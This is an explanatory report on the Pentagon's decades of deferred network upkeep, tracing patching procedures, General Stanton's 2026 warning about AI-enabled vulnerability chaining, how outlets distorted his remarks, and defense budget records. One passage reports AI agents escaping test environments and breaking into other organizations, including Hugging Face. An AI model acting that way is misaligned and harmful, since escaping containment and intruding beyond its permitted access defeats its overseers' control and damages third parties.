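# The Pentagon's deferred network upgrades and the threat from AI-enabled attacks

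## The Pentagon's networks and how they are kept up

The general who defends the US Defense Department's computer networks said in September 2026 that the department had put off their upkeep for three decades. He argued that AI has made the delay dangerous because an attacker can now combine small flaws that defenders used to leave for later.

The general was Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, whose remarks Lawrence (2026) reported for the trade publication DefenseScoop in *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*. The Pentagon has several networks, though Stanton spoke of "our network" in the singular, as officials usually do. Any question about upkeep therefore has to start with which part is meant.

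### Many networks under one name

The Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, calls its networks together the Department of Defense Information Network, or DODIN. The DODIN has 45 areas of operation, according to *JFHQ-DODIN 10 Years On*, an article from AFCEA, a military communications association. These cover the armed services' own networks, weapons systems, the defense agencies and the 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or in a field such as space or transport.

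An order named Operation Gladiator Shield divided the Pentagon's networks into areas. It made a particular commander or director responsible for running and defending each one, according to the U.S. Army's *DoD's network defense headquarters achieves full operational capability*. In September 2024 US Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for operations in computer networks, reaffirmed the arrangement, which DoD Cyber Defense Command calls a "federated environment". If a server goes a year without a fix, responsibility therefore falls first on whichever of the 45 area owners runs it.

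The Pentagon also divides its networks by secrecy, and this division cuts across those borders. NIPRNet, the Non-Classified Internet Protocol Router Network, carries unclassified work such as everyday email and supply orders, and it connects to the public internet through guarded gateways. SIPRNet, the Secure Internet Protocol Router Network, carries information classified up to the secret level, and commanders use it to direct operations. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon’s secret communications network to get upgrade from Booz Allen*, quoted a senior official who promised not to forget that the military fights on SIPRNet. SIPRNet machines are generally harder for an outsider to reach than NIPRNet machines, but more valuable as targets.

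The combatant commands have been running their own everyday computing on both networks. Their roughly 231,000 users at some 200 sites are all due to move to a common network called DoDNet by the end of fiscal 2028, according to Harper (2026) in *DISA issues additional notice to industry for massive migration of combatant commands*. Commanders also build separate networks for single missions or coalitions. Starting one from scratch can take months, according to Stanton's (2026) written Senate testimony, *Statement for the Record*.

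Business systems are the programs that handle pay, logistics and health care. They run on the networks but are not networks themselves. They have their own overseers for security flaws: the department's comptroller for financially significant systems and the Defense Health Agency for medical systems and devices.

The Pentagon must also maintain the computers inside weapons and those inside the equipment that runs a base's power and water, known as operational technology. The military does not restart a missile launcher every time a software company publishes an update. The department's target dates give some idea of the difficulty. It wants zero trust, a security design that checks every user, device and request even inside the network, on operational technology by 2030 and on weapons only by 2035. Senator Mike Rounds cited both dates at a May 2025 hearing, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's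 *Defense of the Department of Defense Information Network* (2025).

### Who does what

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) builds and runs the shared parts of the Pentagon's networks: DoDNet, many of the internet gateways, and a global backbone of undersea cables, fiber and satellite links. Cyber Defense Command defends all of the Pentagon's networks. Stanton leads both organizations. At the 2025 hearing, he said the workforce was roughly 20,000 people, slightly more than half of them contractors, and that he expected DISA to lose about a tenth of its people.

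Cyber Defense Command is much smaller than the other organization, and many rules still use its old name, Joint Force Headquarters-DODIN. It dates to 2015, according to DefenseScoop. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth renamed it and raised its rank within US Cyber Command on May 28, 2025 (Mavica, 2025, *JFHQ-DODIN elevated to subordinate unified command; renamed DoD Cyber Defense Command*). It can direct every service, command and agency on network security, according to DVIDS, the military's media service, but it mostly gives orders that technicians in other organizations carry out.

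The department's chief information officer (Kirsten Davies in 2026) sets policy and oversees DISA. The services and agencies have their own chief information officers. At a March 2026 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, *To Receive Testimony on Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations* (2026), Senator Jacky Rosen defended that arrangement, saying it lets each organization fit technology to its needs. Davies replied that she had found "varying levels of competencies" among them.

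The organizations that own the networks do most of the daily work of maintaining them. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Activities Support Procedures* (2023) requires each service, agency or command to keep an inventory, scan its machines, apply fixes when US Cyber Command orders them and track whatever remains unfixed. The owner also makes the risk decisions, and an "authorizing official" approves its systems to run. This arrangement is awkward because the organization that decides to live with a flaw would also have to pay for the repair, while an intruder who exploits it may be after another organization's data.

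### One patch, from release to installation

A vulnerability is a flaw in hardware, software or settings that an attacker can use. A patch is a software change that fixes a known vulnerability. Suppose a company releases a patch for the operating system on a server in a military logistics office. A home computer would probably install a patch like this overnight. The Department of Defense has a longer process, and its *DoD Vulnerability Management* (2020) sets out most of it.

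Patching starts with DISA, which keeps a central repository of patches for approved software and checks that each one is authentic and unaltered. Machines on the major networks can then download the patch automatically where their software allows, and elsewhere a technician downloads it by hand.

Next, the logistics office has to know that it owns an affected server. The rules require each organization to list all its hardware, software and firmware (the software built into a device) and to scan for missing patches, but an old machine that no current employee installed is easily left off the list. The lists seem to have gaps. Harper reported that when DISA sought contractors for the combatant commands' move, it asked for experience with "unmanaged environments" and with finding the devices on networks the contractor did not already run. Davies told senators in March 2026 that a new cloud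 contract would help the defenders because "we're going to know where all of the cloud compute is", which suggests that the Pentagon did not yet know.

The office then ranks the flaw against all the others waiting. Scores run from 0 to 10, with 9 and above counting as critical, and the most critical go first. With few staff and many flaws that is a sensible way to work, and it is also where Stanton's argument about AI applies. A vulnerability chain is several flaws, often minor, that an attacker uses in sequence to achieve what none allows alone. A queue sorted by the severity of each flaw leaves most of the links in such a chain at the bottom. (The instruction does tell technicians to watch for "codependent vulnerabilities", but only on systems they have already repaired or shielded.)

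The office must then test the patch, ideally on a copy of the system, because DISA's check will catch tampering but won't show whether a genuine patch breaks the logistics program. A legacy system, meaning hardware or software still in use although it is outdated, hard to maintain or no longer supported by its maker, may have no copy, and the people who understood its unusual settings may have retired. Delaying the patch then seems like the responsible choice, sometimes for years.

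For a routine patch, the office records the change and someone signs off. A larger change, such as a new version of the operating system, can trigger a new review of the system's authority to operate, the formal permission to run on the department's networks. Davies told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the risk framework behind these permissions was "broken", "fragmented" and "static". It assesses a system at a single moment, and organizations have trouble obtaining each other's completed security tests for reuse. Rosen worried that if approval moves too fast, bad code could copy itself across the networks before anyone catches it, and Davies agreed that the risk was real. The delay therefore gives some protection, though nobody at the hearing quantified it.

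Many patches also need a restart, so the office needs downtime. DVIDS, a media site, once scheduled a maintenance window from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. on a February night, but a command post often can't go offline that long. In September Stanton described an infantryman under fire with a radio at the far end of a circuit, and said the risk of an unexplained change cutting that soldier off was unacceptable. He was talking about AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions on computers with little human direction, but a bad patch from a human technician would cut the same circuit. Newer systems often have a spare that can take over during a restart, while an old one may be the only machine doing its job. War also leaves fewer quiet nights for maintenance. In March 2026, during Operation Epic Fury, Stanton said DISA's operations center was working out every day how to route traffic around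 problems.

Finally, the office verifies the installation by scanning the server again and comparing the result with the earlier scan, since an installation can fail unnoticed. Monthly scans follow. Verification can stall on an old machine because current scanning tools may not work on it, or its owner may fear that a scan will crash it.

The instruction sets no deadline in days for any of this. Each organization makes its own schedule and must calculate its average time to patch, and US Cyber Command can order particular fixes sooner.

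### When the maker ends support

Vendors eventually stop issuing patches for their products. Much of the trouble is that the products keep working, so nothing visibly forces anyone to replace them. But without a patch from the vendor, the process just described cannot start, and DISA's repository will never receive a fix for any new flaw that someone finds.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before its maker has a patch ready. Normally that condition lasts until the patch arrives. On an unsupported product it lasts until someone unplugs the machine. (The Department of Defense instruction has a looser definition, any "previously unknown" vulnerability, so a count of zero-days depends partly on whose definition the counter used.)

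When a system's owner cannot remove a flaw, which the department calls remediation, the owner can still limit the harm it could do, which the department calls mitigation. For instance, the owner can cut most of an old server's connections or let only a few people log in, and then formally accept the remaining risk. US Cyber Command can also order a system off the network, and the people who depended on it then have to manage without it.

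To prevent this, the instruction requires the department's purchasing policy to plan for replacing unsupported products during a system's life. That planning is part of sustainment, the continuing work and spending that keep a system working, supported and secure after the department buys it. When sustainment falls behind, the department builds up technical debt, which is the accumulated work and cost left by postponed upgrades and quick fixes. Mitigations add to this debt because someone has to maintain the special firewall rule and remember why it exists. In March 2026 Rounds called the department's technical debt a problem "of historic proportions".

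### Three delays that the debate runs together

"Deferred maintenance" can mean late patching, where a fix exists but nobody has installed it. Installing the fix requires staff time, testing and an outage, and may take days or weeks for one machine. After saying "No more" in September, Stanton discussed both patches and the operating-system upgrades that units put off after a new version comes out.

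A deferred upgrade can also mean late replacement, where the equipment or software is too old. Patching does little for a product whose maker has stopped writing patches, so the owner has to buy a successor, get it approved and often rewrite the programs that ran on the old one. This takes years and requires a budget.

Late redesign is harder to see, because a network can be made up entirely of new, fully patched machines and still have a layout that suits an intruder, with dozens of differently built parts and little checking of anyone already inside. Stanton told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2025 that swapping equipment one for one on a "years-long predictable schedule" would no longer keep the department competitive. By that reasoning, even replacing equipment on time is not enough, because it reproduces the old layout. In his 2026 statement, he argued for a common baseline,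 which would give defenders one well-understood environment to protect. He was still making the point in November, when he warned that the department could not move fast enough without a standard architecture, as Harper (2026) reported in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*.

Standardizing the network could let a single flaw expose more machines at once. Stanton testified in 2025 that attackers can exploit a flaw in a technology everywhere the department has deployed it, and a common baseline means wider deployment. However, one round of testing could also clear a patch for all of those machines. Which effect is greater depends on how quickly the department installs patches, so a redesigned network would need prompt patching at least as much as the present one does.

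The delays also worsen each other in more ordinary ways. A server too old to run the current operating system can't install that system's patches, and owners with different setups must each test the same patch. Even so, evidence about one delay can be a poor guide to another. For example, an organization's average time to patch may look excellent because it leaves out every product that no longer gets patches.

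## What General Stanton said and what the Washington Post reported

Much of the press coverage of 30 years of neglect on the Defense Department's networks is based on a speech General Stanton gave on Thursday, September 10, 2026, at the annual Billington CyberSecurity Summit in Washington. A week later the Washington Post published an article about the speech, which other outlets then summarized. Stanton had complained about deferred maintenance, but at least one of those outlets reported that the systems had not had a major upgrade since the 1990s.

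### The speech at Billington

Stanton told the audience that hackers look for gaps in a network the way an attacking force in ground combat looks for a physical gap to get through. He wanted the people who run networks to adopt what he called a "maneuverist" mindset.

Later coverage picked up a passage from the same comparison. Lawrence reported Stanton as saying that everyone in the military understands what it means for a tank, an aircraft or a ship to be ready. But "over the past three decades, we have not treated our network" and data as a weapon system, Stanton said, and the military had "postponed and deferred" their upkeep "to our potential peril".

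A commander who skips a tank's maintenance soon has a tank that won't move, but a server that misses an upgrade usually works just as well the next morning, so nobody has to report that the unit is less ready. Stanton attributed the neglect to how the military thinks of its networks and did not mention budgets in the remarks that Lawrence quoted.

According to DISA, Stanton had already called the network a weapon system at HammerCon, a 2025 conference for cyber professionals, and said that it required rigorous training. He used the same term in his written statement to the Senate in March 2026. At a conference in August 2026, he warned that failing to patch one system can put other functions of the network at risk. His remarks at Billington added the three-decade time span and the admission that the military had kept putting the work off.

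He then made two claims about AI, the first about vulnerability chains. Defenders used to concentrate on fixing critical flaws, he said, but AI lets an attacker link "seemingly insignificant vulnerabilities" into a working attack. Suppose a military office has a staff directory that shows usernames to any visitor, a login page that allows unlimited guesses, and a settings file that any logged-in user can read and that contains an old password for a maintenance account. A technician scoring these flaws separately might rate each one as minor. But an attacker could collect the usernames, guess one weak password, log in, and use the password in the file to take over an account that can install software.

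A backlog of small flaws matters more when attackers can use AI to try combinations of them. Ten flaws give 720 possible sequences of three (10 × 9 × 8), while a hundred give 970,200. Nearly all of these lead nowhere, and a human attacker would give up long before trying them all. An attacker whose software can try them with little effort has less reason to stop. Real attackers don't search blindly, so these figures overstate the growth in useful sequences, but a longer backlog and a faster attacker could still make each other more dangerous.

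His second claim was that the number of zero-days had multiplied "by a factor of ten". Lawrence reported no starting date or source for the count, and did not specify whether Stanton meant zero-days that researchers had found, that companies had disclosed or that attackers had used. If AI tools help friendly researchers find more flaws, the number they find goes up even when attackers have done nothing new, and the software may end up safer once its makers release patches. An increase from 10 to 100 would also be a different problem from an increase from 10,000 to 100,000.

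Stanton said that "static defenses" would fail against AI-enabled attacks and that the military had to automate. But he would not let anyone deploy an AI agent on his network without understanding what it was doing, and he asked whether the people in charge of such agents could code or knew how network connections work. He suggested first testing an agent's changes on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the real network.

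In November he told another conference that the department's networks were too complex to automate safely. According to Harper, he asked the audience to imagine what would happen if they automated a configuration change in the systems they were then running. If he is right, the patchwork of old, neglected systems gives attackers more openings and also delays the automated defenses that are supposed to close them.

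### The Post's article

The Post published its article on September 17. Raw Story, a US news site, gives the fullest account of it in its summary, *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026). According to that summary, Stanton told the summit that the department had chronically underfunded network maintenance to pay for advanced weapons, and that it could no longer keep making that trade-off.

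The Post also reported that repair would be slow. *30 Years of Neglect* (2026), from the Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS, attributes this to cybersecurity experts, who said the outdated systems would take a long time to fix after years of poor maintenance funding. Mamaev's *На Западе заявили, что Пентагон годами откладывал обновление компьютерных сетей* (2026), on the Russian state broadcaster's news site Vesti, quotes the Post as saying the upgrades will need "considerable time". None of the summaries gives an estimate in years or dollars.

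The article also consulted outside specialists. One was Michael Horowitz, who runs the defense and national security program at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He called modernizing the networks "a pretty urgent priority" and warned that adversaries could use the gap to steal military data and disrupt US defenses. He said the networks had been neglected because the department had long treated network security as an afterthought and diverted money to higher-profile initiatives.

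Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit research group, said that linking minor flaws into a major breach used to be a technique for elite hackers, but AI tools have now put it within reach of many more people. "You don't need to be a math genius," he said. If Stanton is right that small flaws have become more dangerous, and Leiserson is right that more people can exploit them, the department has to worry about criminals and minor powers as well as the foreign intelligence services that could always afford elite hackers.

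Leiserson has kept pressing the general case. In testimony to two House Oversight subcommittees, Leiserson (2026), in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, used three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage to argue that Congress must "shore up our institutions". His remark in the Post likewise applies to any organization with a backlog of small flaws. Horowitz spoke about the department directly, but the summaries of the article contain no figures from him. The two specialists make Stanton's argument more plausible without adding a measurement of the networks. (For figures, the Post turned to a 2025 GAO review of the department's IT programs.)

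### How the claims changed in retelling

Two more summaries help clarify what the Post reported. One is *Yapay zekanın ilerlemesiyle Pentagon'un eskiyen dijital altyapısının ulusal güvenlik riski oluşturduğu iddiası*, from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, and the other is *WP* (2026), from the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva. The summaries differ from the speech and from each other on four points.

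| Account | How long, and what | The tenfold rise | Who says money went to weapons | Stanton's command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, on the speech | Upkeep deferred; network not treated as a weapon system for three decades | Zero-days, with no place given | Not in the quoted remarks | Correct |
| Raw Story | No major upgrades for nearly 30 years | Flaws across the department's networks | Stanton | An Army command |
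| i24NEWS | Upgrades postponed for almost three decades | A prediction | The Post | An Army command |
| Anadolu Ajansı | Late investment, with no length given | Security flaws in general, already seen | Not mentioned | Correct |
| Mamaev | Upgrades postponed for almost 30 years | A rise the department has faced | No speaker named | An Army command |
| Govorit Moskva | Upgrades postponed for years | A rise the department has faced | The Post | "Cyber command" |

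The largest change was to Stanton's remark about the 30 years. He said that people had deferred maintenance over three decades, which could still have included a lot of upgrading, much of it late. Raw Story's "without major upgrades for nearly 30 years" would mean that systems had barely changed since the late 1990s. That cannot be true of the networks as a whole. In March, Stanton told the Senate that DISA had already moved more than 40,000 users to DoDNet and was continuously modernizing the global backbone. In 2025 he described replacing equipment, one item for another, on a years-long schedule. Some individual systems may well be 30 years old, but the speech doesn't show which ones.

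Stanton said "the past three decades", but three outlets in different countries all added "nearly" or "almost". They most likely took the qualifier from the Post, which is a small clue that the change began there. The stronger phrase about "major upgrades" appears only in Raw Story, so it may be Raw Story's own.

The tenfold figure also changed meaning. Stanton was speaking of zero-days, and the figure as Lawrence reported it was not a count of flaws on the department's own machines. Raw Story reported that AI had caused a tenfold spike in vulnerabilities "across the Pentagon's aging computer networks". This claim is much more alarming, since it suggests that scans of those networks found ten times as many flaws as before. The slip is understandable, because Stanton followed the number with "that's what we're up against currently", and a listener could take "we" to mean his own networks.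 But a zero-day in a widely sold product affects everyone who runs it, and the worldwide total may rise tenfold while the number affecting any one network rises much less.

i24NEWS turned the figure into a forecast by a "Cybersecurity Agency at the Pentagon". Its article also describes zero-day attacks as disruptive intrusions that need immediate intervention, which leaves out what makes them zero-days, namely that the maker has no patch ready. Even the direct quotation from Stanton has changed: "No more" has become "This ends now". The line was probably translated out of English and back again, so it's best not to rely on the article for anyone's exact words. On the tenfold figure, Anadolu is closer to the speech, reporting a rise that people have already seen and without placing it inside the department.

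Who said that the money went to weapons matters more, because this is the part of the story that assigns blame. Raw Story credits Stanton, whereas i24NEWS and Govorit Moskva credit the newspaper. The quotations from Stanton in the summaries are about putting off maintenance, and none mentions weapons spending. Horowitz did talk about diverted funds. The safest reading is that the Post made the claim with support from Horowitz, and that Stanton may or may not have said something similar. (Senator Rounds had complained in March that the department cut IT budgets to pay for other things, though he spoke of "near-term priorities" and did not name weapons.)

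The outlets may also have encouraged the confusion by trimming the quotation. All five summaries use the line about postponed maintenance but omit the words just before it, in which Stanton complained that the military had not treated its network as a weapon system. Readers are left with the explanation about weapons budgets instead of his. The two are compatible, since an organization that doesn't regard its network as a weapon will probably fund it after the things it does regard as weapons. But they require different evidence. If the budget explanation is right, there should be signs of it in spending records, while the attitude Stanton described could persist for years even with enough money.

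Stanton is an Army officer, and three of the summaries therefore wrongly put him in charge of an Army command. He leads Cyber Defense Command, which belongs to US Cyber Command and defends the networks of every service. The Army has a separate cyber command. This mistake changes the scope of his claim, because a reader could reasonably conclude that he was criticizing the upkeep of only one service's computers.

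### The House hearing on "legacy architectures"

The House Intelligence Committee had scheduled a hearing titled "Persistent Competition and Legacy Architectures" for September 2, eight days before the speech, and it looked likely to supply some of the missing detail. Before the committee had named any witnesses, Legis1, a service that covers Congress, reported that members would examine how the military and intelligence agencies could get rid of outdated infrastructure.

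The hearing was about whether the government had the right agencies with the right powers, not about network upgrades. In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, defined architecture as the "interlocking set of laws, institutions, authorities, and decision-making processes" through which the United States identifies and responds to threats. He asked whether the arrangements Congress set up after the attacks of September 11, 2001 still suited an era of Chinese and Russian espionage. He did mention foreign powers penetrating networks and AI extending the reach of foreign intelligence services.

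David Feith, one of the three witnesses, opened *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* with an imagined crisis over Taiwan in which Chinese attack drones rise from trucks and warehouses beside American bomber bases. The scenario also includes compromised Chinese-made equipment, which makes it broadly relevant to the security of military infrastructure, but it is not evidence about late patches or unsupported servers. Neither the hearing's title nor Crawford's statement supports the claim of 30 years of neglect.

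### The dispute over AI that month

Stanton's speech came during a heated, wider argument about AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had resigned with a warning that the technology could "kill us all" within a decade. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, backed calls to slow its development, as did Elon Musk. President Donald Trump called the alarm a "hoax". According to Anadolu Ajansı, he and Vice President JD Vance doubted the companies' sincerity and wanted development to continue at full speed so that the United States would not lose ground to China.

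AI companies had also been disclosing that their own agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations. Anthropic reported its fourth such incident the day before Stanton spoke. *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026), published the same day as the Post's article, reported that House members of both parties were demanding action after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. All this probably helps explain why a speech about patching made national news.

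Anadolu quotes the Post as reporting that cybersecurity experts found the department's exposure more worrying than the existential debate in the capital. That is a strong claim, and the summaries don't quote Horowitz or Leiserson making it. Horowitz's "pretty urgent priority" is much milder. The two concerns also don't obviously compete. If work on new models slowed, attackers would still have existing AI tools and the department would still have old servers. Someone who thinks Coxon was badly wrong could also accept everything Stanton said about maintenance.

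When DefenseScoop asked Stanton about the Hugging Face breach in November, he called it "eye-opening" and said it "100% reinforced" the approach his organizations were already taking. He also said the same defenses work whether or not anyone intended an attack, so in his view the department needed no separate plan for rogue AI models.

### How much weight the speech can bear

As head of both DISA and Cyber Defense Command, Stanton is better placed than most to know how well the department maintains its networks. He was also admitting a failure by his own institution, which officials seldom do without some reason. But the admission did him little personal harm, since other people were in charge for most of those three decades.

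In his published remarks, Stanton did not say how many systems had missed upgrades, which organizations owned them or how late the work was. At least some of these figures should exist, because the department's own rules require each organization to list its equipment and calculate its average time to patch. Stanton had a good reason to withhold them, since a public list of neglected systems would be very useful to an attacker. The omission shouldn't count heavily against him, but outsiders can't tell from the speech whether the backlog is growing or shrinking. He also gave no baseline for the tenfold rise, and secrecy is a weaker excuse for that because makers and researchers publish a great many flaws.

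His tone in September was also quite different from his tone in March, when he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his organizations were "in a perpetual state of continuous modernization". Senator Rosen invited him to speak about the practical effects of technical debt, but neither his written statement nor his answers in the open session addressed them or mentioned decades of deferral. He may have been franker in the classified session that followed. The two accounts could both be true, because DISA can modernize the backbone while the organizations connected to it put off their own upgrades. But he gave each audience the part that suited his purpose, describing his agency's progress to the people who oversee it in March and urging others to change their habits at Billington.

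Stanton also stands to gain from his warning, because it strengthens the case for funding his networks. GovCIO Media's *DOD Can No Longer Assume Superiority in Digital Warfare, Officials Warn* quotes him as saying that becoming Cyber Defense Command "didn't translate into a whole bunch of resources", and that he was optimistic about the future. The remedy he favors, a standard architecture, would move more of the department's users onto networks that DISA builds and runs. He could still be right, and would ask for the same things if he sincerely believed the networks were in danger, but his interest is a reason to look for confirmation from people with less to gain. Rounds is one candidate, since he called the technical debt historic in March and has no agency to fund, although his subcommittee gets part of its information from the officials it oversees, including Stanton.

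## Budget records: how network upkeep lost money

Senator Rounds chairs the Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. When he opened its hearing on March 24, 2026, he said that defense IT budgets "have long served as the bill payer absorbing cuts to fund near-term priorities", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript. In Pentagon slang, a bill payer is a program that the department cuts to pay for something else. Rounds blamed this practice for the department's technical debt in hardware and software.

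He gave no figures, and neither witness confirmed or disputed the claim in the open session. The way the department pays for its networks makes the claim plausible, but proving it from budget records is much harder.

### How money reaches a network

Congress funds the department through separate appropriations, none of them specifically for the network, and the department may spend each one only for certain purposes. The main ones, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, cover military personnel, operation and maintenance, procurement, and research and development.

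Suppose a base wants to replace an aging logistics program and its servers. Research money would pay to develop and test the new software, and procurement money would buy the servers if the order is large. Operation and maintenance (O&M) money covers most of what keeps the old system running: support contracts, software licenses, civilian technicians' salaries and small purchases such as a replacement switch. A manager who saves on the support contract can't simply put the savings toward new servers, because the money for each comes from a different account.

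The department also has only one year to commit most O&M money, while it usually has three for procurement money and two for research money. An upgrade that depends on O&M therefore needs a signed contract by September 30, the last day of the fiscal year. If a security review delays the contract into October, the office has to find the money again. The department has asked Congress to let it keep 5 percent of O&M for two years, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026).

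Each service and agency draws up its own budget request and decides how much of it goes to networks rather than other needs. General Stanton can order other organizations to make repairs, but he doesn't set their budgets.

Late budgets make it even harder to replace old systems. Congress covers the gap with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that broadly holds spending at the previous year's level and usually bars new programs, though Congress can make exceptions. Under one, an office can keep paying to support its old system but may have to wait to start on the new one. In fiscal 2025 the armed forces spent a whole year under a continuing resolution for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

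### Why upkeep loses in a bad year

When an unplanned expense comes up mid-year, the department needs money it hasn't already committed. It can't easily stop paying its civilian employees or back out of a ship contract. It's much easier in April to take money from an operating-system upgrade planned for August, because officials can postpone the upgrade to the next year without canceling it. New emergencies will compete for money that year too.

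O&M also pays for training, fuel and equipment repairs, so network upgrades compete directly with flying hours for money. A server that misses an upgrade usually keeps working, so the consequences may not appear for years. By then, the person who cut the funding has probably moved to another post.

### A hypothetical example

The figures in this example are invented. An organization runs 100,000 devices of evenly mixed ages, each with a useful life of five years. It needs to replace 20,000 a year but has the money for only 15,000.

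| Year | Devices reaching the end of their life | Replacements | Overdue at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 |
| 6 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 |

In the first year, only one device in twenty is overdue, and none by much. The overdue stock then grows by 5,000 a year until it levels off at 25,000. From year 6 on, only 15,000 devices come due each year, because that is how many the organization bought five years earlier, and the budget covers all of them. An official could then truthfully report that the backlog hadn't grown in years, even though a quarter of the devices were past their useful life.

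The harm from the backlog depends on which devices the organization replaces. If it always replaces the oldest first, each one serves for about six years and eight months. But the oldest machines are often the hardest to replace, since they run programs that nobody dares to move. If the organization keeps replacing easier machines that have just come due, the same 25,000 machines stay in service, and after 30 years they are between 30 and 34 years old. Spending and the size of the backlog are the same in both cases, so a budget total can't show whether a network is slightly behind or contains equipment from the 1990s.

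Clearing the backlog in a single year takes a one-time purchase of 25,000 devices on top of that year's ordinary replacements. After that the organization has to fund replacement in full, at an average of 20,000 a year. (Full funding without the one-time purchase would also clear the backlog, but it would take five years.)

If Congress pays for the one-time purchase and the yearly budget then falls back to covering 15,000 devices, there is no backlog for four years. In the fifth, the 40,000 devices from the catch-up year need replacing, the organization can replace only 15,000, and the entire backlog of 25,000 is back. Real devices don't all last exactly five years, so the backlog would return more gradually. The Senate Appropriations Committee made the same argument about munitions, drones, ships and other military priorities when it warned against relying on "one-time infusions of cash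 alone".

### The IT and cyber totals

The department doesn't appear to be neglecting cyber spending, since it sought an increase of roughly 36 percent in one year. It requested $20.5 billion for cyber activities in fiscal 2027, compared with about $15.1 billion in the 2026 budget, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The 2025 request was about $14.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request*.

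However, the department's whole budget would grow faster, by 44 percent, from $1.01 trillion in 2026 to $1.45 trillion in 2027. Cyber's share would slip from about 1.5 percent to 1.4 percent. But $350 billion of the 2027 request depends on a separate bill. Without such extra money in either year, and assuming none of it was for cyber, the share would rise slightly, from about 1.8 percent in 2026 to 1.9 percent in 2027. Either way, cyber's share is under 2 percent and hardly changes.

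The cyber total also includes a lot of spending that isn't upkeep. About $7.7 billion of the 2027 request is for operations in cyberspace, of which US Cyber Command would get $4.1 billion. Another $633 million is for research. The remaining $12.1 billion would pay for existing security work and for new investments, including zero trust, new encryption and the security of weapons. MeriTalk gives no breakdown between the two.

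Ordinary computers and networks mostly fall under IT, which has a separate total from cyber. The 2025 request included $49.6 billion for IT, more than three times the cyber figure, according to the Congressional Research Service. The summary of the 2027 request has a line for cyber but no total for IT. The White House published a 2027 IT total of $75.7 billion, but it excludes the Pentagon, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. The available totals therefore don't show whether the Pentagon's IT spending has kept pace with the rest of its budget since 2025.

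Washington Technology's market analysis *A $1.5 trillion defense budget* (2026) is the closest thing to a network budget. It puts network and communications programs at $15.5 billion in the 2027 request, with the largest share, $6.6 billion, going to the Air Force. The biggest single program in the category is the Air Force Physical Security System, at $1.7 billion, which, judging by its name, has more to do with guarding bases than maintaining networks. Categories this broad don't show how much money goes to upkeep.

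None of the totals separates the cost of running old systems from the cost of building new ones. The type of appropriation doesn't show the split either, because procurement money can buy a new router of the same old design and O&M can pay for a modern cloud service. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that most of the software military commands use is a recurring O&M expense and that the department's special appropriation for software is still a limited pilot. A rise in O&M could therefore mean that old systems are getting more expensive to run or that the department is replacing them with subscriptions. Government-wide estimates of spending on old IT don't resolve this, since the Defense Department's mix may be quite different.

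A better measure would be the share of the networks' needs that the budget covers, but the budget summaries don't include it. The department does calculate this share for some other areas, such as what it calls core readiness, meaning operations, training and maintenance. It says its 2027 request would cover 96 percent of those requirements, on average. If the share for networks were around 75 percent, as in the hypothetical example, Rounds's complaint would be easy to confirm.

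### Cuts and transfers on the record

The 2026 war with Iran is the clearest recent case in which a near-term priority strained the accounts that pay for upkeep. Operation Epic Fury began on February 28, almost halfway through a fiscal year whose budget didn't account for it. In May the acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, told House appropriators that the cost had reached $29 billion, which the department acknowledged was incomplete. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, later estimated the cost at $34 billion to $42 billion.

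Lackey, chief operating officer of Onebrief, argued in July that the war had drained the 2026 operation and maintenance accounts. Adm. Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, had said the service was already cutting training exercises, flight hours and instruction for recruits. Lackey expected the shortage to affect software for military commands too. Onebrief sells such software, and he disclosed his commercial interest. His evidence of a general shortage is good, but he didn't name a network upgrade that the war had delayed.

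The war also created new network expenses. Stanton told senators in March that his staff had to decide in real time whether to lease another circuit to get critical data through. Leasing an emergency circuit counts as network spending, but it doesn't upgrade old servers elsewhere.

On June 24 the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, including $67.1 billion for defense. The defense portion included $17.3 billion for operating costs and $21 billion for munitions. A further $5.1 billion was for "cybersecurity and autonomy", but the request did not specify how much would go to each, so the department could spend the money on patching or on drones.

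The best-documented example of the kind of cut Rounds described, in which money moves from upkeep to a near-term priority, involves buildings rather than networks. The military's larger presence on the Mexican border had cost it $2.64 billion, according to a July report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. *Pete Hegseth is worried about the Pentagon’s ‘Soviet-style bureaucracy’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the department took the money from construction projects, facility maintenance and accounts for moving personnel.

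More cuts may come in fiscal 2027, for which the Department of War lists $19.4 billion in savings, including $13.3 billion that would come from contracts for services. That could affect the networks, because contractors make up slightly more than half of the workforce that Stanton described to the Senate in 2025. The department promises to protect "critical priorities" but doesn't say whether network maintenance is one. It also says that every dollar it saves will be "reinvested into the lethality of the force", an unusually open statement that support services should give up money for fighting power. These savings can't have caused the backlog Stanton complained about, because fiscal 2027 began three weeks after his speech.

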